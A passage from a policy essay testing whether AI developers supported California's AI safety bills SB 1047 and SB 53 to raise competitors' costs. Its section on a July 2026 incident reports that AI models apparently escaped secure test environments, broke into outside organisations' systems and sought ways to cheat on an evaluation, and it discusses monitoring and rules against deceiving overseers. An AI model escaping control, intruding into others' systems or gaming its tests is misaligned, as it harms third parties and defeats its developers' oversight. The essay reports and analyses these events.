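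He also wrote, as a reassurance, that the bill would affect Anthropic and other large developers "while largely exempting smaller players". A company trying to raise startups' costs would have seen that exemption as the bill's main defect. His statement fits the peer version of the theory well, because a company trying to raise its large competitors' costs has no reason to oppose exempting smaller ones.

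The passage closest to the peer version is about other companies' frameworks. Amodei named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as developers that had adopted them, but said some companies still had none and others had been vague about theirs. He wrote that Anthropic, as a company that "invests heavily in safety", wanted to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry".

He did not name the companies that lagged behind. Among the large developers, Meta and xAI are the most likely, because both published their frameworks only in 2025. By Anthropic's own account, then, requiring a framework would have changed little for Google and OpenAI, two of its most important competitors, so it would have been a poor way to burden them.

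Publishing a framework is also a fixed cost that a company as rich as Meta could easily afford, so this duty alone would have brought Anthropic no extra sales. But Amodei warned that a law requiring only transparency would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He therefore favoured stronger incentives, for example through liability, insurance or private regulators. These could have led a careless competitor to test for longer before each release, which would have helped Anthropic's sales.

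They would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe, which was the reason Amodei gave. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years. Like OpenAI, he thought national security was in theory a federal matter, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

He wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. Outsiders can check his sincerity by looking at whether Anthropic became more willing to accept detailed requirements by 2026 or 2027, since a company that objected only to their cost should have kept objecting.

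### Musk's endorsement

Musk announced his support for SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly passed it. He wrote that it was "a tough call" that would upset some people, but that "all things considered" California should "probably" pass the bill (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He added that he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years, "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk" (Reuters, 2024, *Elon Musk voices support for California bill requiring safety tests on AI models*).

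Musk proposed no amendments, so his post can't be used to test predictions 3 and 4. He also spoke for himself rather than for xAI, although Astral Codex Ten listed the company as a supporter of the bill.

Musk's claim to have called for AI regulation for 20 years is hard to check, but he certainly did so long before he had a company like xAI to protect. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and that governments should regulate it before something went wrong (Fortune, 2017). A few weeks later he told Tesla's investors that the government should first gain "insight" into what companies were doing, and then decide which rules were appropriate (Fortune, 2017). He later said that the rules should apply to advanced AI at Tesla too, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*.

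In April 2023, Musk wrote that he had used his only private meeting with President Obama to argue for AI regulation instead of promoting his companies. Fortune (2023) dates a dinner between the two to February 2015. In November 2023, at the British government's AI Safety Summit, Musk said that regulation would be annoying but that "having a referee is a good thing" (Fortune, 2023).

This record makes it unlikely that Musk invented a concern about AI in 2024 to help xAI. It is weaker evidence of why he backed this bill, because a general call for regulation places no burden on a company. Axios also pointed out that he had called for a six-month pause in AI development while his own AI projects went ahead, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals used.

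### What did xAI stand to gain or lose?

Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun training large models. In August 2024, xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, according to Hetzner. SB 1047 would very probably have covered its next models, since by 2025 xAI was one of the few developers with a model above SB 53's computing threshold.

In the startup version of the thesis, companies like xAI are the victims. xAI was a year old and still building the products it hoped would help it catch up, and the bill would have required it to set up a safety programme before training its first covered model. Prediction 5 is that such a company will oppose the rule, but xAI's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill.

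The startup version can explain Musk's endorsement only by treating xAI as an exception. Musk was extremely rich and, as Hetzner observes, not an "average challenger". In the fixed-cost model, an entrant that can easily pay for compliance may gain if the cost keeps later entrants out. But a company able to train a covered model could usually afford compliance too, so Musk could not have expected the bill to keep out many competitors. His endorsement fits the startup version poorly, though better than an endorsement from an ordinary startup would have.

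Musk's support is also hard to explain with the peer version, because xAI had not yet published a safety framework. If the bill had forced careless developers to spend more, xAI would have been among them.

Perhaps Musk hoped that the bill would slow the leaders down, but that would have helped xAI only if its competitors lost more time than it did. Suppose that xAI is six months behind OpenAI and that the law adds six weeks of testing to every new model. Both companies are delayed equally, so xAI is still six months behind. If its safety team is less experienced, xAI might lose more than six weeks and fall further behind.

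Musk's quarrel with OpenAI suggests another motive. He helped found the company in 2015, fell out with Sam Altman and had sued it twice by the time of his post. OpenAI had announced its opposition to SB 1047 five days earlier. Musk may have enjoyed taking the other side, or been willing to bear some costs himself to see OpenAI regulated. This would be hostility to a rival, but not the strategy of raising rivals' costs, which has to leave the instigator better off. He may also have posted when he did because the legislative session was about to end.

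Dan Hendrycks may simply have persuaded Musk to endorse the bill. Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser and had founded the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors. Astral Codex Ten, whose account draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, guesses that he deserves much of the credit for the endorsement. That is plausible, since Musk had worried about AI for years and Hendrycks knew the bill well.

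### xAI and California's AI laws after 2024

xAI registered no position on SB 53 in September 2025. Its clearest later action concerned a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to publish summaries of their training data. On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued to overturn it. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, explains that the summaries must cover 12 kinds of information and that the duty extends to systems released since January 2022.

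xAI argued that the law violated the US Constitution by forcing it to speak and by taking its trade secrets without compensation. In January 2026 it asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued, and claimed that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). That was a strong claim about a law that Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls "modest on its face".

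xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013 is consistent with Musk's endorsement of SB 1047. AB 2013 covers training data, not catastrophic risk, and SB 1047 would have let developers remove trade secrets from the documents they published. A company can consistently accept a duty to describe its safety tests and reject a duty to describe its data. But the case shows that xAI will fight a California transparency rule when it thinks the rule would expose something valuable, so Musk's general enthusiasm for a "referee" is a poor guide to how his company will treat a particular law.

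The case also doesn't support the version of the theory in which large companies use regulation to burden startups. AB 2013 requires small companies to publish summaries too, so a large company that wanted to burden startups might have welcomed the law, or at least not opposed it. xAI had spent heavily on finding good data and did not want competitors to learn what it had used, which gave it a reason to resist the law that many startups did not share.

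On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown that it was likely to win. The law stayed in force, and xAI appealed to the federal appeals court for the western states, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

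## How did positions change with the lighter SB 53?

In 2025 the same companies faced SB 53, a second bill by the same author that would cost them far less. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that their support should have weakened, because SB 53 burdened rivals less (Prediction 2). If the companies simply wanted to avoid the cost of regulation, their opposition should have softened.

Anthropic supported SB 53 more strongly than it had SB 1047, and none of the developers that opposed SB 1047 in 2024 registered a position against SB 53. OpenAI asked for a way to avoid the state's rules, but a year later it asked California to make them stricter.

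### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after amendments narrowed the bill and four days before the Assembly voted. Anthropic had never asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, but it wrote of SB 53, "We encourage California to pass it". It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates", and for exempting startups.

Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It said a compulsory rule would create a "level playing field". Either a sincere developer or one trying to burden careless rivals could make this argument.

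The requests Anthropic made in July 2024 are more revealing, because SB 53 met most of them. It let developers choose their own safety frameworks, gave them longer to report most incidents, left contractors out of the whistleblower rules and required no checks on cloud customers.

SB 53 left out the clause on the quality of frameworks, which was the request most likely to raise competitors' costs. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway and did not include that clause in its list of improvements it still wanted. This is strong evidence against the peer version of the thesis.

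The improvements Anthropic did list were modest. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, which fits the peer version because it already published such material. But writing up tests is a fixed cost that any large developer can afford. Anthropic also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, and worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. In 2024 it had wanted that threshold only to rise. A lower threshold could have brought in smaller developers, though only under the law's lighter duties.

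*SB 53 FAQs*, written when the revenue threshold was still $100 million, gives critics another reason for suspicion. It identifies only OpenAI and xAI as developers known to have met both the revenue and compute thresholds, so Anthropic may have endorsed a bill that would at first have bound two of its rivals but not itself. Any such advantage would have been brief, because SB 53 also covers a company that has only started training a large enough model, and Anthropic described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern.

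The endorsement is also somewhat inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier safety argument. Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone would be too weak, and SB 53 required little beyond transparency. Anthropic mentioned "lessons learned" from SB 1047 but did not say what they were. It may have concluded from the veto that nothing stronger could pass.

### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

News reports in 2026 described OpenAI as a former opponent of the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had lobbied against it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) dated the opposition to 2024, when the bill before the legislature was SB 1047.

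OpenAI's best-known statement from 2025 is a letter to Newsom of 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (Lehane, 2025). Lehane did not name SB 53 or any other bill, or state a position. OpenAI's formal position letters name the bill and state a position. The subject line of its letter to Wiener has "OPPOSE" after the bill number (OpenAI, 2024), and the subject line of its letter to Newsom about SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, ends with "SUPPORT" (OpenAI, 2026).

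Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a similar framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, since it had just announced that it would sign the European code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models for national security risks. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that "larger companies are in a better position to bear".

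Lehane did not name SB 53, but he was almost certainly writing about it. Wiener had added the transparency rules to the bill a month earlier, and Lehane wrote that the European code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering.

Lehane's proposal would have removed much of the bill's force. Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty if OpenAI breaks a promise in its published safety framework. Under the proposal, OpenAI could have replied that it already complied because it had signed the European code, and California would have had to leave the matter to European regulators. An agreement with a federal agency would have had the same effect, even if the agency had no power to impose penalties.

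Lehane did not ask Newsom to reject the bill, so it is more accurate to say that OpenAI sought an alternative to complying with it than that OpenAI formally opposed it. Lehane later wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published in September 2026, that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That was true by then, but it does not fit OpenAI's position in September 2025, when the company was not among the bill's registered supporters.

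The final law includes a much narrower version of his idea. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules if it is at least as strict. The European code and voluntary agreements do not qualify.

The letter contradicts the startup version of the thesis. In a post about it, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Under the theory, large companies would exploit this advantage, but OpenAI cited it as a reason to spare small ones. OpenAI gave up little by asking, since SB 53 already placed its main duties on large developers, and sympathy for startups may have made the rest of the letter more persuasive. Even so, a company hoping to burden startups would not have asked the state to spare them.

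The proposal fits the peer version of the theory slightly better. Meta had refused to sign the European code, so it could not have used that route, but it could still have made an agreement with a federal agency. The proposal would therefore have given OpenAI little or no advantage over Meta.

Lehane also argued that state rules would raise OpenAI's own costs relative to its foreign rivals'. He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would "benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors".

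### Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

After the legislature had passed SB 53, Meta said that the bill had "areas for improvement" but was a step in the right direction. SB 53 did not contain the liability rules that had been Meta's main objection to SB 1047. The statement is still weak evidence of support, because it came too late to influence the legislature. Meta was also putting tens of millions of dollars into new political groups that favoured lighter regulation of AI.

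Google registered no position on SB 53, after registering "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047. Microsoft, which had been neutral on SB 1047, also registered no position. Cost avoidance would predict both responses, because SB 53 was cheaper to comply with.

xAI registered no position either. Musk had backed the heavier bill in 2024, so his company's silence on the lighter one is the only case that resembles prediction 2. The resemblance is slight, because Musk had spoken only for himself.

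### The trade associations and the late amendments

Several associations that had opposed SB 1047 took milder positions on SB 53. The table shows the positions that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded for its hearing on 11 September.

| Association | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 11 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | Asked Newsom to veto it | Oppose unless amended |
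| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet | Opposed | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Asked Newsom to consider a veto | Opposed |
| Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | Opposed |

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation also opposed SB 53. The Insights Association registered "oppose unless amended". These positions matter for interpreting the developers' silence because Google and Meta both belonged to the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

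That association, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet explained their objections in a joint letter. They thanked Wiener for recent improvements but considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and for more flexibility when a company could not establish the facts of an incident within 15 days. They also thought quarterly reports to the state on the risks of internally used models were unnecessary and could expose sensitive information.

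The associations wanted SB 53 to state that a developer's duties did not extend to models that unrelated parties had substantially modified, a request similar to Meta's complaint about SB 1047. Overall, their objections were narrower than they had been to SB 1047 and concerned matters such as deadlines and fines.

By then they had already won substantial concessions. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on 27 August that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry before a decisive committee vote. The amendments followed on 5 September, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed them to "opposition concerns", which fits Winshell's account of industry lobbying.

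Besides dropping audits and cutting penalties, the amendments:

- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, leaving a state department to make recommendations to the legislature;
- let developers give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing their assessments;
- protected false statements about risk if the developer made them reasonably and in good faith;
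- limited some categories of reportable incident to events that caused actual harm.

The committee did not say which opponent had asked for which change. Wiener was also trying to win over Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill, and may have made some of the concessions to satisfy him. But most of the changes lowered costs or legal risks for every large developer, including those with weak safety programmes. Companies trying to limit their own costs would seek such changes.

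### Did support fall with the burden?

Anthropic is the clearest test of prediction 2, because it was the only developer to formally support either bill. Its support grew as the burden on its competitors fell, which is the opposite of the predicted change.

A defender of the thesis could answer that a lighter rule is sometimes more profitable for its supporter. In the earlier example of a three-firm market, each firm has a gross profit of 9. If a strict rule adds 1.2 to the marginal cost of two firms and 1 to that of the third, the third firm's gross profit falls to about 8.1, because its own costs have risen nearly as much as its rivals'. If a lighter rule adds 0.1 to the rivals' marginal costs and only 0.02 to the third firm's, the third firm's gross profit rises to about 9.2. The third firm should therefore oppose the strict rule and support the lighter one.

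Anthropic's behaviour would fit this pattern if SB 53 had raised its rivals' marginal costs. But the bill mostly created fixed costs, which were far too small to drive a large developer out of the market. The simpler explanation is that SB 53 removed most of the provisions Anthropic had objected to.

Cost avoidance explains well why the other companies changed their positions. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had less to fear from SB 53, and all three were less hostile to it than to SB 1047. Cost avoidance also explains why OpenAI, which could already meet the conditions of the alternative it proposed, tried to avoid a second set of duties.

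The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the lighter burden, however, because much else changed between the two bills. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and his working group had then recommended disclosure, so a company that attacked SB 53 would have been attacking the approach of the governor's own experts. The veto also lowered the ambitions of anyone who wanted a stronger law.

The companies had also grown. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, xAI's value rose from $18 billion in early 2024 to as much as $200 billion, while investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in April 2025. A given fixed cost matters less to a larger company, so even SB 1047 might have met less resistance by 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to follow the European code, which required some of the same work as SB 53, so the bill added less to their costs than one would expect from its text alone.

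Preemption is harder to account for. In 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google supported federal proposals to block state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed them. A company that expected Congress to override California's law had less reason to spend money or risk goodwill fighting it. Or a company might have accepted a mild state law in the hope that Congress would copy it.

The federal threat continued after SB 53 passed. President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI, and Wiener responded in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

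These differences weaken conclusions about Google and Microsoft the most, because their silence could have several causes. They matter less for Anthropic, because it listed its objections one by one in its 2024 letters, and most of those objections did not apply to SB 53.

### The incident of July 2026

OpenAI had begun to praise SB 53 before the incident became public. On 15 July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), Lehane credited California with establishing the "core disclosure framework" for frontier AI. He hoped that similar laws in several states would add up to a national standard that Congress could then adopt, an approach he called "reverse federalism".

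He wanted states to agree on published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. The audits went beyond SB 53. But he warned that adding much more would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. At that point OpenAI was asking California to keep its law in line with other states' laws.

Later that month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

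SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents qualify if they involve catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July incident arguably came close to this last category, but the state said it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

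The September 2025 amendments' limits on reportable incidents may have contributed to this gap. Wiener told Pho that replacing SB 1047 with a narrower law had been a mistake.

### What OpenAI asked for in August 2026

On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team asked on LinkedIn for two changes to SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a developer's internal controls.

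SB 53 already required large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. OpenAI's amendment would have required them to take a specific step to address it.

In September, Lehane described another requirement that OpenAI had advocated in California. If a model under development broke into another organisation's systems and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected data, the developer would have to promptly notify that organisation in writing. If this had been law in July, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face.

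Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53 as a law. Anthropic had suggested stronger rules when it endorsed the bill, but that was before the bill became law.

The request had little chance of immediate success because the legislature had only ten days left to pass bills that year. In September OpenAI endorsed four other California bills that had passed, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for young people and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. As Lehane described them, none contained the monitoring duty. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the governor's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September.

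### Why would OpenAI want a stricter law?

The incident is by far the most obvious reason for OpenAI's request to California. OpenAI's models had escaped during an evaluation, entered another company's systems and exposed a gap in the law, and the company proposed rules for that situation. Only five weeks before the request, on 15 July, Lehane was warning states against adding too much to their laws.

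It could have changed OpenAI's position by persuading its leaders that the danger was real. Lehane similarly attributed OpenAI's new support for some of the other California bills to "the recent jump in capabilities". The company also said that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some work on the model until it had better security.

OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that the request could help it show regulators and investors that it favoured safe development. A public request made ten days before the end of the session was an easy way to do this. The narrow definition of a serious incident fits this motive too, because a model that escaped without threatening another organisation's confidential information would not count. But the request is also consistent with OpenAI believing in the rule it proposed,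 and a company can have both motives.

The remaining possibility is that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of the technology company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies like OpenAI may be able to absorb the costs of such safeguards when their competitors cannot. This applies the theory of raising rivals' costs to startups, but OpenAI's own proposals count against it. Lehane wrote in September that frontier safety rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups or small developers. If California extended the monitoring duty to all frontier developers, Kimura's concern would be more realistic for a company that had trained a very large model but had little revenue.

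The peer version of the theory is more plausible. By September OpenAI was monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and had expanded monitoring during training and evaluation. It said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. Since OpenAI had already accepted these costs, a law requiring similar measures would have added little to them, but it would have imposed new costs on a competitor without such monitoring.

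The delays matter most. If monitoring takes 2% of a developer's computing and the developer spends $1 billion a year on training and testing, monitoring costs $20 million a year, which a large company can easily afford. But if monitoring also delays a model that would earn $50 million a week by two weeks, the developer loses up to $100 million in sales, some of which could go to OpenAI. This request fits the peer version of the theory better than anything OpenAI asked for in 2024 or 2025.

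Several facts weaken that interpretation. Anthropic and Meta had just experienced similar incidents, so they had good reason to improve their monitoring even without a law. Lehane also proposed developing monitoring standards with other developers, which could lower their compliance costs. And OpenAI would have given up the freedom to relax its own monitoring later if a competitor was about to overtake it.

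OpenAI may still have wanted its competitors to bear the costs it had just taken on. A company that slows down for safety loses sales to those that do not, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage. Distinguishing this motive from an attempt to gain an advantage would require knowing how much monitoring Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were already doing in August 2026, and whether OpenAI knew that they were doing less.

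## Did Anthropic back regulation to burden its competitors?

Anthropic is the only leading developer that formally supported either California bill, and it kept asking for AI laws in 2026. If any developer was trying to raise its rivals' costs, it was most likely Anthropic. The record fits poorly with the usual accusation that Anthropic wants to crush startups. It is harder to rule out that Anthropic wanted to burden its large competitors, because a company that only wanted safer AI would have taken the same position on SB 53.

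### David Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

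In August 2026, after leaving the White House post, Sacks repeated the charge on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) describes Sacks's theory that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt strict rules. Under this theory, only Anthropic can easily comply with the rules, so startups and open-source models stop being a threat.

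This argument fits the theory of raising rivals' costs because it depends on a difference in costs, not just on Anthropic liking regulation. But the evidence from SB 53 doesn't support the claim that only Anthropic had a cost advantage. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had safety frameworks when the bill passed, and Google and Microsoft were much richer than Anthropic. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with" the law, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

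On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major technology company to publish its plan for following SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). This shows that Anthropic was ready, but the law didn't take effect for another 13 days, so it doesn't show that competitors were struggling to comply.

### What Anthropic and its defenders replied

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress had made no progress on a national one. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help "the entire ecosystem", and he compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine.

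Dario Amodei answered a week after Sacks's post. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and "proposed an early version of it". He slightly overstated the exemption, since a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to file short reports. Anthropic's own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold.

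He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is a good argument about startups that build products on Anthropic's Claude models, since rules that drove them out of business would reduce Anthropic's sales. It doesn't apply to the few startups that train very large models of their own and compete with Claude. For those, the exemption matters more.

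An exemption can also be good public relations. Amodei told KQED in 2025 that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". The exemption therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic cares about small competitors, but Anthropic did give up the main way SB 53 could have hurt them. A company trying to raise startups' costs would not have done that, whatever the benefit to its reputation.

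Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his investment firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, also quotes him praising Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI safely, and saying that "some other labs" disregarded safety. If Hoffman was right, three of Anthropic's biggest competitors already took care over safety, so a law requiring it would have added little to their burden.

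The accusers had interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Elon Musk, who publicly agreed with Sacks's attack on Hoffman, owns xAI. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that many critics of the industry would agree that frightening talk about AI makes developers seem more valuable and helps them shape regulation, but it finds the argument unconvincing coming from Sacks and Musk, who had direct access to the president. The claim could still be true, but their interests are a reason to check it.

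### The best case against Anthropic

Sacks spoke of startups, but a stronger accusation would concern Anthropic's large competitors, which are too big for the exemption to protect. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". This answers the accusation about startups but not the one about large competitors, because Anthropic would benefit from slowing down frontier companies as long as it lost less time than the others.

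Anthropic might well lose less than its competitors, because it already did much of the safety work that such laws require. A competitor that had skimped on this work might have to delay its next release, and some customers would probably switch to Anthropic rather than wait.

Anthropic's position on a Massachusetts bill in 2026 fits the peer version of this account, in which a careful developer supports a rule that its large competitors resist. The state Senate's version of the bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic's support for it put the company at odds with other large technology firms, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI wrote to lawmakers suggesting that they consider something closer to the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits.

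Anthropic may also have been better prepared for such a schedule. Since February 2026, it had been committed under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to publishing a risk report every three to six months. But the bill also had supporters who sell no AI models, including the advocacy group Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Their support shows that people can want frequent evaluations for safety reasons, but it doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

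Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a proposal published in June 2026, gives critics another argument. It would tie penalties to a company's global annual revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. If the penalty were 1% of revenue, Anthropic would owe $650 million, while a company with revenue of $400 billion would owe $4 billion, even if most of its money came from advertising. Google and Meta would therefore face larger penalties than Anthropic for the same violation. But they would pay only if they broke the rules, and lawmakers have an ordinary reason to link fines to revenue if they want to deter very rich companies.

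### The same facts without the bad motive

Unless a common rule binds all developers, a careful developer whose competitors skip safety tests must either lose customers to them or cut its own testing. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without such a rule, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

A small game shows how this works. Suppose Anthropic and a rival each choose to be careful or hasty. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profits and the risk of a disaster that would harm everyone. Anthropic's number comes first.

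| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is careful | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| Anthropic is hasty | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

If the rival is careful, Anthropic gets 12 by being hasty and only 10 by being careful. If the rival is hasty, Anthropic gets 8 by being hasty and only 5 by being careful. Anthropic therefore does better by being hasty whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both end up with 8, although each would get 10 if both were careful. Neither company can bring about that outcome alone, but a law that requires both to be careful can.

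Now suppose Anthropic chooses to be careful anyway while its rival is hasty. Anthropic gets 5 and the rival gets 12. If a law then requires care from everyone, Anthropic's score doubles to 10 and the rival's falls to 10. An accuser would describe this change as Anthropic using the law to take business from a competitor, and a defender would describe the same change as the law stopping the competitor from profiting by cutting corners.

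This is why Anthropic's support for SB 53 can't settle whether it wanted to burden its competitors. Its talk of a "level playing field" can't settle that either, because Wiener's office, which doesn't sell AI models, used the same phrase in a press release.

The two motives should still lead to different behaviour in some cases. In the game, once the law forces the rival to be careful, Anthropic would get 12 instead of 10 by being hasty itself. A company that only wants an advantage should therefore seek rules that bind its rivals but not itself. A company that wants everyone to be careful should accept rules that go beyond what it already does, even when they are inconvenient. It should also accept changes that make compliance cheaper for its rivals, provided that their models remain as safe, whereas a company trying to burden its rivals should resist those changes.

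### What Anthropic did about its own burdens

In 2024, Anthropic asked for the removal of most of SB 1047's penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. Those penalties threatened careless developers most, so the request is the clearest evidence that Anthropic was not pursuing the peer strategy at the time.

The request reflects less well on Anthropic's willingness to accept constraints on itself. Under the July 2024 text, state officials could have decided that Anthropic's own framework was too weak, a new constraint even for a careful company. Amodei told KQED that he had feared having to follow precise tests that would soon be out of date. That concern is reasonable in a young field, but a company that just disliked supervision could have given the same reason.

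Anthropic's changes to its own policy also complicate both sides' arguments. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this with a much narrower commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world might become less safe.

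That is the argument about being undercut, and this time Anthropic acted on it by weakening its own promise. The change makes its earlier warning more credible, because a developer did loosen a commitment under competitive pressure. It also gives sceptics good reason to doubt how much Anthropic will sacrifice for safety. The change weakens the peer version too, which assumes that Anthropic already bears burdens its competitors don't. A law that required developers to pause in dangerous conditions would now be stricter than Anthropic's own policy.

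SB 53 did not prevent the change. Anthropic had praised the law because it meant a company's transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Under SB 53, a developer can abandon a safety commitment if it publishes the new framework and explains why.

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for more than disclosure. Amodei had told Newsom two years earlier that detailed rules might make sense within two or three years, and the Advanced AI Framework partly matched that prediction. As Anthropic summarised it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework included independent evaluation and government authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". No developer's voluntary programme gives the government a veto over its products, so this authority would have bound Anthropic well beyond its existing practice.

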